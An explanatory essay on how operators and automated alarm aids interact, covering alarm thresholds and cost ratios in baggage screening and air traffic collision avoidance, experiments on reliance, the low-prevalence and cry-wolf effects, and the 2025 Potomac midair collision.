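Designers can use the same formula to set the aid's threshold. If the machine acted alone, the invented setting of 90 percent hits and 10 percent false alarms would be best at a cost ratio of 10,000. At a ratio of 100,000, a machine of the same sensitivity should flag about 98.5 percent of dangerous bags and 35 percent of harmless ones. The chance that an alarm was true would then fall from 1 in 1,112 to about 1 in 3,560.

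The new setting would cause more false alarms, but only about one unflagged bag in 444,000 would be dangerous, compared with one in 90,000 under the old setting. If missing a dangerous bag costs 100,000 times as much as searching a safe one, screeners with no evidence of their own would have to search every bag under the old setting. Under the new one, they could clear the unflagged bags, nearly two-thirds of all bags, and the total cost would fall by half.

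Collision avoidance is an extreme case. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that jet transports now have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. The designers of ACAS X assigned a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory, then tuned these penalties to balance safety against needless alerts. TCAS follows hand-written rules instead. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that in some situations more than 80 percent of its alerts occur during normal procedures that pose no risk of collision. In MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025), James Kuchar attributes TCAS's false alarms to aircraft flying close together, which is more common now than in the 1980s, when engineers designed the system.

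Poor prediction also increases the number of alerts. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) explains that many systems assume each aircraft will fly in a straight line, then enlarge the danger zone around it in case it turns or climbs. This keeps the risk of collision low but produces more alerts. Better prediction can reduce both missed threats and unnecessary alerts. In simulations in the 2012 paper, ACAS X had a 47 percent lower collision risk than TCAS and issued 40 percent fewer alerts, though it issued 38 percent more during approaches to parallel runways.

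Some high false-alarm rates are set without a careful weighing of costs. In 2000, Swets and colleagues observed that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate and said nothing about false alarms, and that manufacturers built the systems to match. They also cited an estimate that an explosives detector the FAA had considered in the 1980s, with a hit rate of 95 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, would have raised 5 million false alarms for each true one.

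Whether five million needless searches per bomb is too many depends on how the cost of a search compares with the harm from a missed bomb. If each needless search cost $5 in staff time and delay, finding one bomb would cost $25 million, which is less than the price of a new airliner, even before counting the people on board. A high share of false alarms is therefore not enough reason to reject an aid, but this holds only if the officer who opens the five-millionth bag still searches carefully enough to find the bomb.

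Designers usually set an aid's alarm threshold to optimize its own hits and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods found that this does not give the best joint performance of the aid and operator. They recommend taking the operator's workload into account, because an operator can examine only so many alarms properly.

### Comparing unlike costs

Deciding whether to search a bag means weighing a possible death against a few minutes in a line, even if nobody names a cost ratio. In the worked example, an airport that searches flagged bags and clears the rest is acting as if the ratio were between 1,111 and 90,000. Critics could call a specific ratio such as 10,000 arbitrary, because the two harms have no common unit. But the range is wide, so officials who disagree by a factor of ten may still agree on what to do.

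The ratio of the costs is enough, so nobody has to put a price on each outcome. The 2010 report by Kochenderfer and colleagues gives a collision a cost of 1 and an alert a cost of λ, which is one divided by the cost ratio. Designers may find λ hard to choose directly, so the report suggests starting from the level of safety they want and using whatever value of λ achieves it. Designers can also set the highest false-alarm rate they can tolerate and find as many dangers as possible within it.

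These methods make the choice easier, but they can also hide it. If an airport caps searches at 10 percent of bags and keeps the cap when the threat becomes ten times greater, it is treating a missed bomb as only a tenth as costly as before. The formula assumes that costs simply add up, although a thousand extra searches in one morning may do more harm than the same number spread over a month. It also assumes that the operator's own costs match everyone else's, which they often don't.

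### Unknown probabilities

The formula also depends on prevalence, and an error in prevalence matters as much as an error in the cost ratio. If one bag in 100,000 were dangerous instead of one in 10,000, an alarm would justify a search only at a cost ratio above 11,111. At a ratio of 10,000, the screener should clear flagged bags unless something else looked suspicious. Swets and colleagues calculate that differences in how common HIV is among the groups tested could move the best β from 3,000 to nearly 1.

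A lack of data on the events a tool must detect is a more serious problem in some fields than in others. Cancer registries give radiologists a good estimate of prevalence. For collision avoidance, Katz and colleagues describe how researchers modeled the behavior of aircraft near one another, using nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States. Nobody has comparable records of bombs in baggage. Past attacks are also a poor guide because attackers can adapt, for instance by choosing a material that the software tends to miss.

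Officials can still work out how common bombs would have to be to change their decision. Suppose they judge a missed bomb to be as bad as 10 million needless searches. With the invented aid, searching flagged bags is worthwhile if more than one bag in 90 million contains a bomb, which at 2.5 million bags a day is one bomb every five weeks. Searching all bags is worthwhile only above about one in 1.1 million, or about two bombs a day. Officials then need to judge only whether bombs are rarer than both rates, between them or more common than both. Even that is difficult, because bombs may be rare partly as a result of the searches, which deter people from bringing them.

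### When operator and aid see the same thing

The two-threshold rule treats the operator's evidence as independent of the aid's, but both often examine the same image and may react to the same feature. Suppose an aid flags 90 percent of dangerous bags and 10 percent of harmless ones, including every bag that contains a dense organic block. Such blocks appear in 45 percent of dangerous bags and 5 percent of harmless ones. By itself, seeing a block raises the odds that a bag is dangerous ninefold. But half of the flagged bags of each kind contain a block, so seeing one after the alarm does not change the odds further.

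A screener who counted the block as further evidence would put the odds of danger at about 1 to 123, when they were still 1 to 1,111. At a cost ratio of 500, that mistake would lead to a needless search. A screener could make a similar mistake with an unflagged bag. No unflagged bag contains a block, so not seeing one is no extra reassurance.

The rule still works if the operator judges how strong the evidence is among only the cases that the aid has flagged, or only those it has passed. In effect, this means giving most weight to evidence that the aid cannot detect. A screener may recognize a detonator and wires when the software responds only to the material. A controller may have heard a pilot confirm an instruction to level off, while the conflict alert assumes that the aircraft will keep climbing. Such knowledge can easily justify overriding an alarm. But operators often don't know which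 features triggered the alarm, so they cannot tell whether they are seeing new evidence or the same evidence the aid used. Meyer and Kuchar concede that such overlap is common and that their estimates of what an aid can add are therefore probably too high.

### When a false alarm is dangerous

In air traffic control, a false alarm can lead to a needless turn that itself causes a collision, which limits how much worse a miss can be than a false alarm. If one needless turn in 2,000 caused a collision as bad as the one the controller was trying to prevent, a miss could be at most 2,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Placing a higher value on life would not raise this limit, because it would make both errors count for more. The controller should order the turn only if it is more likely to prevent a collision than to cause one.

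An alarm can also do harm by taking the controller's attention from other traffic. In a sample from 22 American facilities, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) estimated that 81 to 87 percent of 607 conflict alerts were nuisance alerts (*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*). Yet each alert is meant to make the controller stop and look. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) surveyed 26 controllers for *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*. Of these, 19 said that false conflict alerts increased their workload and 10 said that the alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. According to IFATCA (2024), the international federation of controllers' associations, nuisance alerts have led some air traffic services to switch off their safety systems completely.

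An alarm interrupts the controller as soon as it sounds, even if he or she then dismisses it. The interruption is therefore no reason to comply with the alarm or to override it, but it is a reason for the designer to raise the aid's threshold or make less urgent alerts easier to ignore. Looking into the alarm takes further attention, and the controller can still decide whether to give it. If a five-second look caused the controller to miss another conflict once in 100,000 times, looking would be worthwhile as long as more than one alert in 100,000 revealed an equally serious conflict that the controller would otherwise have missed. Allendoerfer and colleagues recorded whether and when controllers responded to alerts, but not how often an interruption led to a mistake elsewhere, which a designer would need to know to set the threshold.

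## How people respond when the stakes change

Under the optimal rule, an operator who learns that a miss has become twice as harmful should act on half as much evidence of danger as before, whether or not the aid has raised an alarm. Psychologists have made opposite predictions about what people actually do. People with more to lose might check the aid's advice more carefully and override it more often, or they might rely on it more because they doubt their own judgement or have no time to use it. Hoff and Bashir (2015) interpreted some early results as a sign that people generally favour automation under risk.

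The predictions conflict less than they seem to, because a screener who fears missing a bomb should become more willing to search bags, whether or not the tool flags them. An experimenter would record more reliance by counting the alarms this screener accepted, but less by counting the unflagged bags let through. If the false alarm is the costly error, the pattern should reverse. A controller who fears turning an aircraft into another's path should question conflict alerts more, and be more willing to trust the tool when there is no alert.

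### Experiments that raise the stakes

When people can check an aid, they usually check it more if an error would be more serious. In an experiment published in 2008, 16 adults aged 18 to 28 and 16 aged 65 to 74 performed a counting task with an imperfect aid, and the experimenters varied the penalty for a wrong answer. As the penalty rose, participants less often accepted the aid's answer without counting for themselves. The younger adults adjusted more than the older ones. Overall, though, both groups tended to rely on the aid too little.

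A virtual-reality experiment published in 2023 varied the stakes by changing how far participants could fall. Sixty-five people played the operator of a transmitter on another planet. On each trial they had to diagnose the state of the atmosphere from up to four readings, coat a ramp with the matching alloy and walk out along it. If the coating was wrong, the ramp cracked, and they fell unless they stepped back in time. The ramp was half a meter above the ground in some blocks of trials and 70 meters in others. For 34 participants, an aid named the exact condition and the alloy to use, and the experimenters asked them to verify its answer. The other 31 had an aid that only narrowed down the possibilities, so they had to take readings themselves.

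The people who received a full diagnosis took more of the necessary readings at 70 meters than near the ground, but even at 70 meters they took fewer than the people who had only a hint. They also checked less as the session went on, with a steeper decline near the ground. Their stated trust in the aid did not differ between the two heights, even though they checked it more when the danger was greater. The aid never made a mistake, so the extra checks had no errors to catch. The analysis left out three people who never checked the aid, so it may make participants look slightly more careful than they were.

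Describing a task as high-stakes can change how people behave, even when the stakes aren't real. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications on the verification of alerts* (2016), Wiczorek and Meyer had 72 Israeli students look for the digit 3 in a blurry image that disappeared after one second. An aid indicated whether the digit was there. Students could answer at once or give up 2 points to see the image again for three seconds. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, and the total determined a possible bonus. The researchers described the task as cancer screening with an alarm system in half of the conditions, and as sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid in the other half.

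The students looked again more often when they thought of the task as cancer screening, but only with an aid that was prone to false alarms. With an aid that was prone to misses, or one that made both errors equally often, the story made no clear difference, and Wiczorek and Meyer had no firm explanation for this. The payoffs were identical under both stories, so a student who cared only about points would have looked again equally often in each. Turning a wrong answer into a right one was worth 20 points, and a second look raised the expected score if it increased the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points.

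The students also checked "no target" messages more often than "target" messages, even when both were right 80 percent of the time. The cancer story widened this gap, which fits the idea that higher stakes mainly reduce reliance on "no target" messages when a miss seems the worse error. But the students sorting tissue showed the gap too, perhaps because looking for a 3 still felt like looking for a target.

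### Time, workload and the means to check

In all of these experiments, people had the means and time to verify the aid's advice. People who doubt an alarm but can't check it can only obey or ignore it. In one series of four laboratory experiments, at most half of the alarms were true, and most participants ignored many of them. They ignored far fewer when they could check the underlying information, regardless of how much effort checking took. The benefit depended on how busy they were with other tasks.

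Evidence that people rely more on an aid under risk is weaker. Lyons and Stokes (2012) gave participants a simulated military navigation task with advice from both a human and an automated tool. Participants relied more on the tool when an attack was more likely. However, the human adviser proposed a route without giving reasons, and in the high-risk condition that route always contradicted the record of past attacks. Participants may have preferred the advice they could understand. Perkins and colleagues (2010) used a story about driving hazards to create risk in a route-planning task, and participants relied on the automation less when the risk was high.

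Sato and colleagues (2020) told some participants that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly. The threat had no overall effect on performance, attention or trust, but the threatened group reported more trust in the aid when their workload was heavy. This is consistent with the idea that busy people rely more on automation when they need to avoid errors, though the effect was small and was in self-reported trust rather than use of the aid.

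If these results carry over to real work, a radiologist should respond to higher stakes by looking longer, because they don't have to answer immediately. A screener can rotate the image for a few seconds before the line backs up. A controller with several converging aircraft may have no time to verify an alert, and could well respond to higher stakes by complying faster.

### Answering alarms at the rate they are true

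When people cannot check an alarm, they often respond to roughly the same share of alarms as are true. Psychologists call this probability matching, and no cost ratio would justify it. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave participants alarms of varying reliability and found that most responded this way. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they answered about a quarter of them.

Suppose a quarter of alarms are true, the operator cannot tell which, and ignoring a true alarm does ten times as much harm as answering a false one. If each needless response counts as one unit of harm, the totals over 100 alarms would be as follows.

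| Policy | Cost ratio 10 | Cost ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer every alarm | 75 | 75 |
| Answer a random quarter | 206 | 37.5 |
| Ignore every alarm | 250 | 25 |

Matching never gives the lowest expected loss. The operator should answer every alarm at a ratio of 10 and none at a ratio of 1. A person who matches exactly also ignores the stakes, because their response rate depends only on how often the alarms are true.

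An operator who responds to alarms about as often as the alarms are true is not necessarily matching. A controller who acts on one conflict alert in six may have looked at the traffic and picked out the one that mattered. Matching is a mistake only to the extent that the operator chooses among alarms arbitrarily, as participants tend to do in experiments that give them no other information.

Wiczorek and Manzey also found that people responded to alarms according to how reliable they believed the alarms to be, but trust in the system did not explain the link between its reliability and their responses. One reason may be that laboratory participants have little to lose. Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, had 88 people perform a simulated flight task while a signaling system, correct either 90 or 60 percent of the time, helped them with a second task.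 The experimenters told half the participants that poor performance would make the session longer without extra pay. Frequent false alarms reduced compliance, and trust helped explain this, but only in the group under threat. So a questionnaire about trust may predict behavior better when errors have consequences than when they don't.

### Rare dangers and sluggish thresholds

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked untrained volunteers to search for targets in images somewhat like those baggage screeners see. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did, as Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) recount in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

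Wolfe and Van Wert explained the effect by two changes in how people search. When targets are rare, people give up sooner on an image in which they have found nothing, and they raise their threshold, the amount of evidence they need before they call a suspicious item a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that the threshold rose by about 1.8 standard deviations when targets became rare. Sensitivity (*d′*) did not reliably change.

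That estimate is probably too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Caruso and colleagues also lacked the data they needed for more than half of the results that met their criteria. Still, they expect almost any future study to find a shift in the same direction.

A higher threshold is sometimes right, because the optimal threshold rises as targets become rarer and falls as misses become more serious. To see which effect is larger, suppose that Wolfe's volunteers also wrongly reported a target in 7 percent of harmless images when half of all images contained one. Their *d′* would then be about 2.95. With the same *d′* and a prevalence of 1 percent, the optimal threshold would give the following results.

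| Cost ratio | Targets missed | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 30% | 0.8% |
| 99 | 7% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 24% |

If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, the volunteers should have missed more than half of the rare targets. They missed 30 percent, so they raised their threshold less than the rule required. Psychologists have long known that when either the payoffs or the prevalence changes, people move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. They call this "sluggish beta", after the symbol for the threshold.

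Set against the costs of a real checkpoint, the same 30 percent is far too high. It would be the best miss rate only if a missed bomb were six times as bad as a needless search. At a ratio of 99, the rarity of the target and the cost of a miss would cancel out, and the volunteers should not have moved their threshold at all. Above that they should have lowered it. (The calculation attributes every miss to the threshold, although some must have come from ending the search early.)

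Professional experience does not seem to stop people from missing a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals (radiologists and airport security officers). In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues reported that newly trained American checkpoint screeners also missed rare targets. Kunar and colleagues cite other work that found the effect among medical professionals in clinical practice. The closest evidence for air traffic control comes from driving, where people notice fewer road hazards when hazards become rare. Song and Wolfe found this only when they told participants after each trial whether they had been right.

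Feedback after each search generally makes the effect of rare targets larger, according to Caruso and colleagues. When targets are rare, searchers are told almost every time that there was nothing to find, and they learn to expect nothing. Radiologists don't get feedback after each image, and baggage screeners get it mainly for test images and searched bags. Experiments with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate how much rarity affects these operators. On the other hand, most of the experiments used a prevalence of 2 to 5 percent, and few went below 1 percent, as cancer screening does.

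### What payoffs and practice changed

If people set their thresholds for the wrong payoffs, changing the payoffs should help. Navalpakkam and colleagues paid people to find a target among lines of different orientations, rewarding correct answers and penalizing misses, and the low-prevalence effect shrank. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) had people look for several targets, some more common than others. Participants found the rare targets faster and more accurately when those carried a higher reward, but when reward and prevalence conflicted, prevalence had the stronger influence. That again suggests that thresholds respond only sluggishly to payoffs.

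Kunar and colleagues tried to change behavior without using money. They recruited people with no radiology training from a university pool and had each of them read 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancerous mass that the researchers had added. In one experiment, 40 people first read a neutral description of breast screening. Half of them also read that wrong diagnoses could delay treatment and that their careful search might help to save lives. This second group missed fewer cancers, and the researchers found no increase in false alarms. The group also took longer over images without cancer, which suggests that they searched more thoroughly. With only 20 people in each group, however, the researchers could easily have missed a modest rise in false alarms.

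Telling people that they were performing badly helped less. In another experiment, the researchers gave 20 readers invented feedback after each block, saying that most people missed 20 percent of cancers while they were missing about 40 percent. These readers missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but they also raised more false alarms, and their *d′* did not improve. When the researchers gave invented figures for both kinds of error, false alarms rose and misses did not fall. Asking people to sign a pledge to do their best reduced misses in a search for letters but made no difference with mammograms, possibly because they already took the medical task seriously.

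Wolfe's group tested several more practical remedies in 2007. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, these included pairing up searchers, forcing slower responses and adding other, more common targets. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were frequent and searchers received feedback. Searchers then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

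The same idea worked with the newly trained screeners. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, they examined five sets of bags, and guns, knives and bombs were rare in all but the fourth. The screeners found threats more reliably in the fourth set, and the improvement continued in the fifth, when threats were rare again. The test doesn't show how long the benefit would last, because it included only one set after the fourth.

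Airports project pictures of weapons onto images of real bags to train and monitor screeners. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether the presence of such pictures also improves detection. They had 102 undergraduates search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 percent of the ordinary displays. For about half of the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among 250 ordinary ones. Each extra display contained a T, which was circled in red after the student answered. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than the other students did, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 percent.

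In later experiments in the series, the extra displays helped mainly with targets that closely resembled the ones they showed, so a screener who often sees projected pistols may get no better at finding an unfamiliar explosive. The benefit also seemed to come from making targets appear more common, not from the feedback alone. In the first experiment, the extra displays raised the share of displays with a target from 10 to 25 percent. At a checkpoint, where explosives appear in only 1 or 2 percent of images even with the projected ones, the effect could be much weaker. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that readers found no more cancers with inserted test cases than when two people read each image.

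### What points and stories leave out

An experimenter can create a penalty ratio of 1,000 by deducting 1,000 points for a miss and one point for a false alarm. The optimal threshold depends only on this ratio, so points are enough to test whether people can set their threshold accordingly. But points cannot reproduce the fear of causing a death, and many experiments do not reproduce the ratio either. Wiczorek and Meyer deducted 10 points for either error and relied on the cancer story to convey the real stakes.

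The virtual-reality experiment came closer to a real threat. Participants rated the ramp as riskier at 70 meters, though not extremely risky, and they knew they could not be hurt. The researchers concluded that experiments with nothing at stake probably exaggerate how little people check a highly automated aid at work. One reason to doubt this is that the ramp seemed less risky to participants by the end of a single laboratory visit than at the start, especially at 70 meters. The sense of risk could also fade at work, where a screener may go years without meeting a real bomb.

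Experience can also increase reliance for good reasons. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 people track a target while an imperfect aid helped them detect threats. Over the experiment's four quarters, participants complied more with the aid's alarms, relied more on its silence and scored higher. Less checking is a problem only when the stakes and the aid's reliability call for more, and a score that deducts a few points for each error may obscure a single miss with serious consequences.

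Most of these experiments used simple yes-or-no aids or none at all. The experiments on AI advice that Raees and Papangelis reviewed relied mostly on lay participants, so they are weak evidence of how a radiologist would treat a modern model's advice on a possible cancer. The mammogram experiments by Kunar and colleagues also used untrained readers, and 4 percent of the images contained a cancer, compared with less than 1 percent in American screening. Kunar and colleagues leave open whether a reminder of the stakes would help radiologists, who may already be highly motivated by the importance of their work.

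## What frequent false alarms do to operators

When operators repeatedly respond to alarms and find nothing wrong, they learn that the aid makes mistakes. They often start responding more slowly or stop responding, and some of the alarms they ignore are true. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Designers set a low threshold for alarms, and accept many false ones, because a miss usually does far more harm, but this helps only if operators still act on the true alarms.

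In laboratory experiments, the effect depends on the share of alarms that are true, known as the positive predictive value. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) describes a 1995 experiment in which people responded promptly when at least 39 percent of alarms were true, but much more slowly when only 25 percent were. Going by CASRA's figures, the share at a real checkpoint would be between 4 and 20 percent.

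### False alarms and nuisance alerts

An alert can be useless to the operator even when the danger is real. Allendoerfer and colleagues list seven ways this happens in air traffic control and call all such alerts "nuisance alerts".

| Why the alert doesn't help the controller | Example |
|---|---|
| The aircraft would have stayed apart anyway | One is about to make a planned turn that the software doesn't know about |
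| The controller is already acting | The alert sounds while the controller is giving the instruction |
| Another controller is responsible | The aircraft are in somebody else's sector |
| People are keeping the aircraft apart by another method | A pilot can see the other aircraft and has agreed to avoid it |
| The alert repeats | Noisy radar data set it off again after the controller has dealt with it |
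| The alert is too loud or too long | The sound lasts 10 seconds when 5 would do |
| The software has misplaced an aircraft | One aircraft appears on the display as two |

Only the alerts in the first and last rows are false alarms in the strict sense, because no conflict is coming. The other five can accompany a real conflict. All seven interrupt the controller needlessly, and any of them could teach a controller to expect the next alert to be useless. In the 1990s, accident investigators found that someone at an American facility had muffled the altitude-warning speaker with paper and masking tape.

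Better tracking can remove a false alarm, but to remove a nuisance alert the software would need the information the controller has. Diack and colleagues, whose survey of controllers appeared earlier, also had three experienced controllers review 315 conflict alerts from West African upper airspace between January and November 2023. Only two were true. In 258 cases, the system had failed to align radar data with the positions that aircraft broadcast, and raised an alert about a duplicate track. Repairing that fault would remove more than four-fifths of the alerts without changing the threshold, but 55 of the remaining 57 would still be false.

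Seven of the 26 controllers in the survey said they simply switched off these alerts. The other 19 said they looked into an alert before acknowledging it. None of the alerts led to an incident, and the controllers had other warnings that were more accurate and predicted further ahead, so ignoring this one may have done little harm.

### Screeners who ignored true alarms

The clearest sign of a cry-wolf effect among professionals comes from baggage screening. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners on simulated x-ray images. The screeners were aided by simulated explosives detection that varied in sensitivity (*d′*) and positive predictive value. The aid added little where screeners did well unaided and were confident. An aid with a high *d′* helped them a great deal where they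 did worse and were less confident.

The screeners acted on alarms less often when fewer of the alarms were true. One aid flagged 20 percent of harmless bags, and only 30 percent of its alarms were true. Screeners using it ignored about half of its true alarms on difficult targets.

Dismissing alarms is reasonable when almost none of the dismissed alarms are true, as the worked example showed. But these screeners dismissed many true alarms, in the cases where they most needed help. When 30 percent of alarms are true, the odds that a bag is dangerous after an alarm are 3 to 7. If missing a bomb is 10,000 times as bad as searching a bag needlessly, a screener would need evidence favoring "harmless" by more than 4,000 to 1 before clearing the bag. Not seeing a bomb is much weaker evidence than that when the bomb could be well hidden.

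Neglect on this scale can cancel the benefit of a low threshold. Of the two aids from CASRA's newsletter compared earlier, the first had the same false-alarm rate and positive predictive value as this one and caught 86 percent of explosives, while the stricter one caught 60 percent. If screeners act on half of the first aid's true alarms, it leads them to 43 percent of the explosives. The stricter aid would lead them to more, provided they acted on at least 72 percent of its true alarms. (The calculation assumes that these hit rates hold for difficult targets, and it leaves out explosives that the screeners find for themselves.)

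The difficulty of the images must partly explain why screeners ignored alarms, because a screener who sees nothing suspicious has some reason to doubt the alarm. But difficulty alone does not explain why they complied less often as the share of true alarms fell.

### Controllers who acted before the alert

Christopher Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) expected to find the same pattern in air traffic control but did not. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, they analyzed radar tracks around 495 conflict alerts at American centers that handle cruising traffic. They classed 45 percent of the alerts as false, with a range from 28 to 58 percent. Controllers at centers with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true or that controllers at those centers responded more slowly. Controllers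 had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert began.

The researchers concluded that the FAA did not need to change the alert software substantially. That is a strong conclusion to draw from only five facilities, the number given in a conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009). With so few, a modest cry-wolf effect would be hard to distinguish from other differences between the facilities. The alerts were also fairly trustworthy. Even at the worst center, about 42 percent were true, above the level at which people slowed down in the 1995 experiment.

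Allendoerfer and colleagues studied controllers' voice recordings as well as radar data. When controllers in their 2007 sample responded to a conflict, they did so before the alert 67 percent of the time. The estimate that 81 to 87 percent of alerts were nuisance alerts is consistent with counting both these late alerts and the ones controllers didn't respond to. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) counted only alerts that got no response as unnecessary, which is why its figures, quoted earlier, are lower, at 62 percent in cruising airspace and 44 percent nearer to airports.

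Wickens and colleagues' figure for cruising airspace is lower still, at 45 percent, because they asked whether the aircraft were really about to come too close, not whether the controller already knew.

None of the unanswered alerts in the 2007 sample ended with aircraft closer than the rules allow. This is reassuring about typical alerts but does not rule out rare failures. The sample contained at least 267 unanswered conflict alerts, and zero errors in 267 is statistically compatible with an error rate as high as about 1 in 90.

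Anticipation also limits what these studies can reveal about the cry-wolf effect. If a controller has already turned an aircraft before the alert sounds, the case doesn't show whether false alarms have made the controller less responsive. Testing that requires true alerts that surprise the controller, and both samples contain few of them. The closest cases in Wickens and colleagues' data are conflicts whose geometry was hard to picture. In these, controllers relied more on the absence of an alert but complied less when one sounded. Alerts therefore had the least influence in the conflicts where controllers most needed them, much as the explosives aid had the least influence on difficult targets.

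### When people can check the alarm

In the four experiments mentioned earlier, Manzey and colleagues gave 256 participants the same basic task, and participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them. Controllers can check an alarm by looking at the radar display to see whether two aircraft are converging. Screeners can look at the image again, but that may not settle whether a well-hidden explosive is there.

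In the first experiment, 56 students monitored a simulated chemical plant while doing mental arithmetic. About six containers a minute went through a quality check, and the students had five seconds to follow or reject the automated aid's verdict on each one. They had no other information about whether a container was faulty. The aid caught 80 percent of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 percent of good ones. The researchers varied the share of faulty containers so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the alarms were true.

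Thirty-five students worked with alarms that were true half of the time or less. Sixteen ignored more than 90 percent of the alarms, another 16 ignored some and answered others, and three answered all or nearly all of them. When only 10 percent of alarms were true, students answered about 16 percent on average.

People who ignored every alarm were often right to, because a miss and a false alarm each lost them 2 points. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the arithmetic. The habit becomes dangerous when people carry it into work where a miss does thousands of times more harm.

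The second experiment let 80 new students check the container's actual state. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do arithmetic. This time, hardly anyone ignored alarms. Of the 32 students whose alarms were true 10 or 30 percent of the time, only two ignored more than half of them by the end. The rest checked almost every alarm, so they made better decisions than students with more reliable alarms. Students answered 98 percent of alarms correctly when 10 percent were true, compared with 87 percent when 90 percent were true, because many students with the more reliable alarms complied without checking.

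Checking the alarms reduced the amount of arithmetic students completed. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were true, they completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Students also treated false alarms and misses differently, although the scoring weighted them equally. Many accepted a 10 percent risk of a false alarm when 90 percent of alarms were true, but almost nobody accepted the same risk of a miss when 90 percent were false.

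Although checking an alarm took about 14 seconds in the third experiment, only three of 60 students ignored more than 80 percent of alarms. Adding another task in the fourth experiment changed how people responded, so being able to check alarms may do less to protect a controller who has 12 aircraft on the radio.

Hospital staff can usually check an alarm by looking at the patient, but they leave many unanswered. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite research from 1988 in which operating-room alarms sounded as often as every four and a half minutes, and up to 75 percent were false or a nuisance. In a study from 2000, anesthetists responded to only 3.4 percent of alarms. Like controllers, the anesthetists may already have known about the problem in many cases. But in interviews published in 2004, hospital staff said that because there were so many alarms, they no longer responded to all of them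 and sometimes missed critical ones. These figures are decades old and concern equipment alarms, so they are a poor guide to how often doctors now override warnings from prescribing software or AI.

### The collision over the Potomac

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet operated by PSA Airlines collided about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. A conflict alert had been sounding in the control tower. The investigators' analysis, published in Homendy's *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, describes in unusual detail how a controller responded to a true alert in a place where most people expected alerts to be useless.

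Controllers at the tower said they heard conflict alerts "often". Some concerned aircraft that were already flying away from each other, and others continued after the controller had dealt with the problem. In the 30 minutes before the collision, the alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions. This is not a count of alerts, because one could last through several transmissions and others may have sounded in between. Any of three algorithms can trigger the alert. Some predict where the aircraft will go and others respond to where they are now, but the sound and the flashing letters are the same for all three, however serious the conflict.

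About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor pilot said he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, meaning he would keep clear of it himself, and the controller agreed. The alert began about 26 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's final report, while the controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter. About six seconds later he asked the Black Hawk crew whether they had the jet in sight, and then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch at that moment and blocked most of the instruction. The pilot again said he could see the jet, and the controller again left him to avoid it.

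The controller's six-second response was quick compared with the 14 to 204 seconds that expert tower controllers took, on average, to notice various abnormal events in a study Homendy cites. An instant response would have left the two crews 26 seconds instead of 20. The content of the controller's message mattered more than the delay. FAA rules called for a safety alert to each crew, giving the other aircraft's position and, if possible, an instruction to turn, climb or descend. The investigators concluded that such an alert could have allowed either crew to avoid the collision. They suggest that under heavy workload, asking whether the pilot could see the jet took less thought than composing a full warning.

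So the accident is weak evidence that frequent alerts made this controller slow to respond. They may have made him take the alert less seriously, but one case can't settle that. He also recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan of the traffic, so he may not have been responding to the alert. His assistant heard the alert while writing notes. The supervisor did not remember hearing it, but the investigators attribute his reduced alertness to complacency and to having worked for more than four hours. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the board, calls desensitization "a concern". More narrowly, the board formally found that cues to the severity of a conflict would make the controller's task easier and would probably speed up responses to the most critical alerts.

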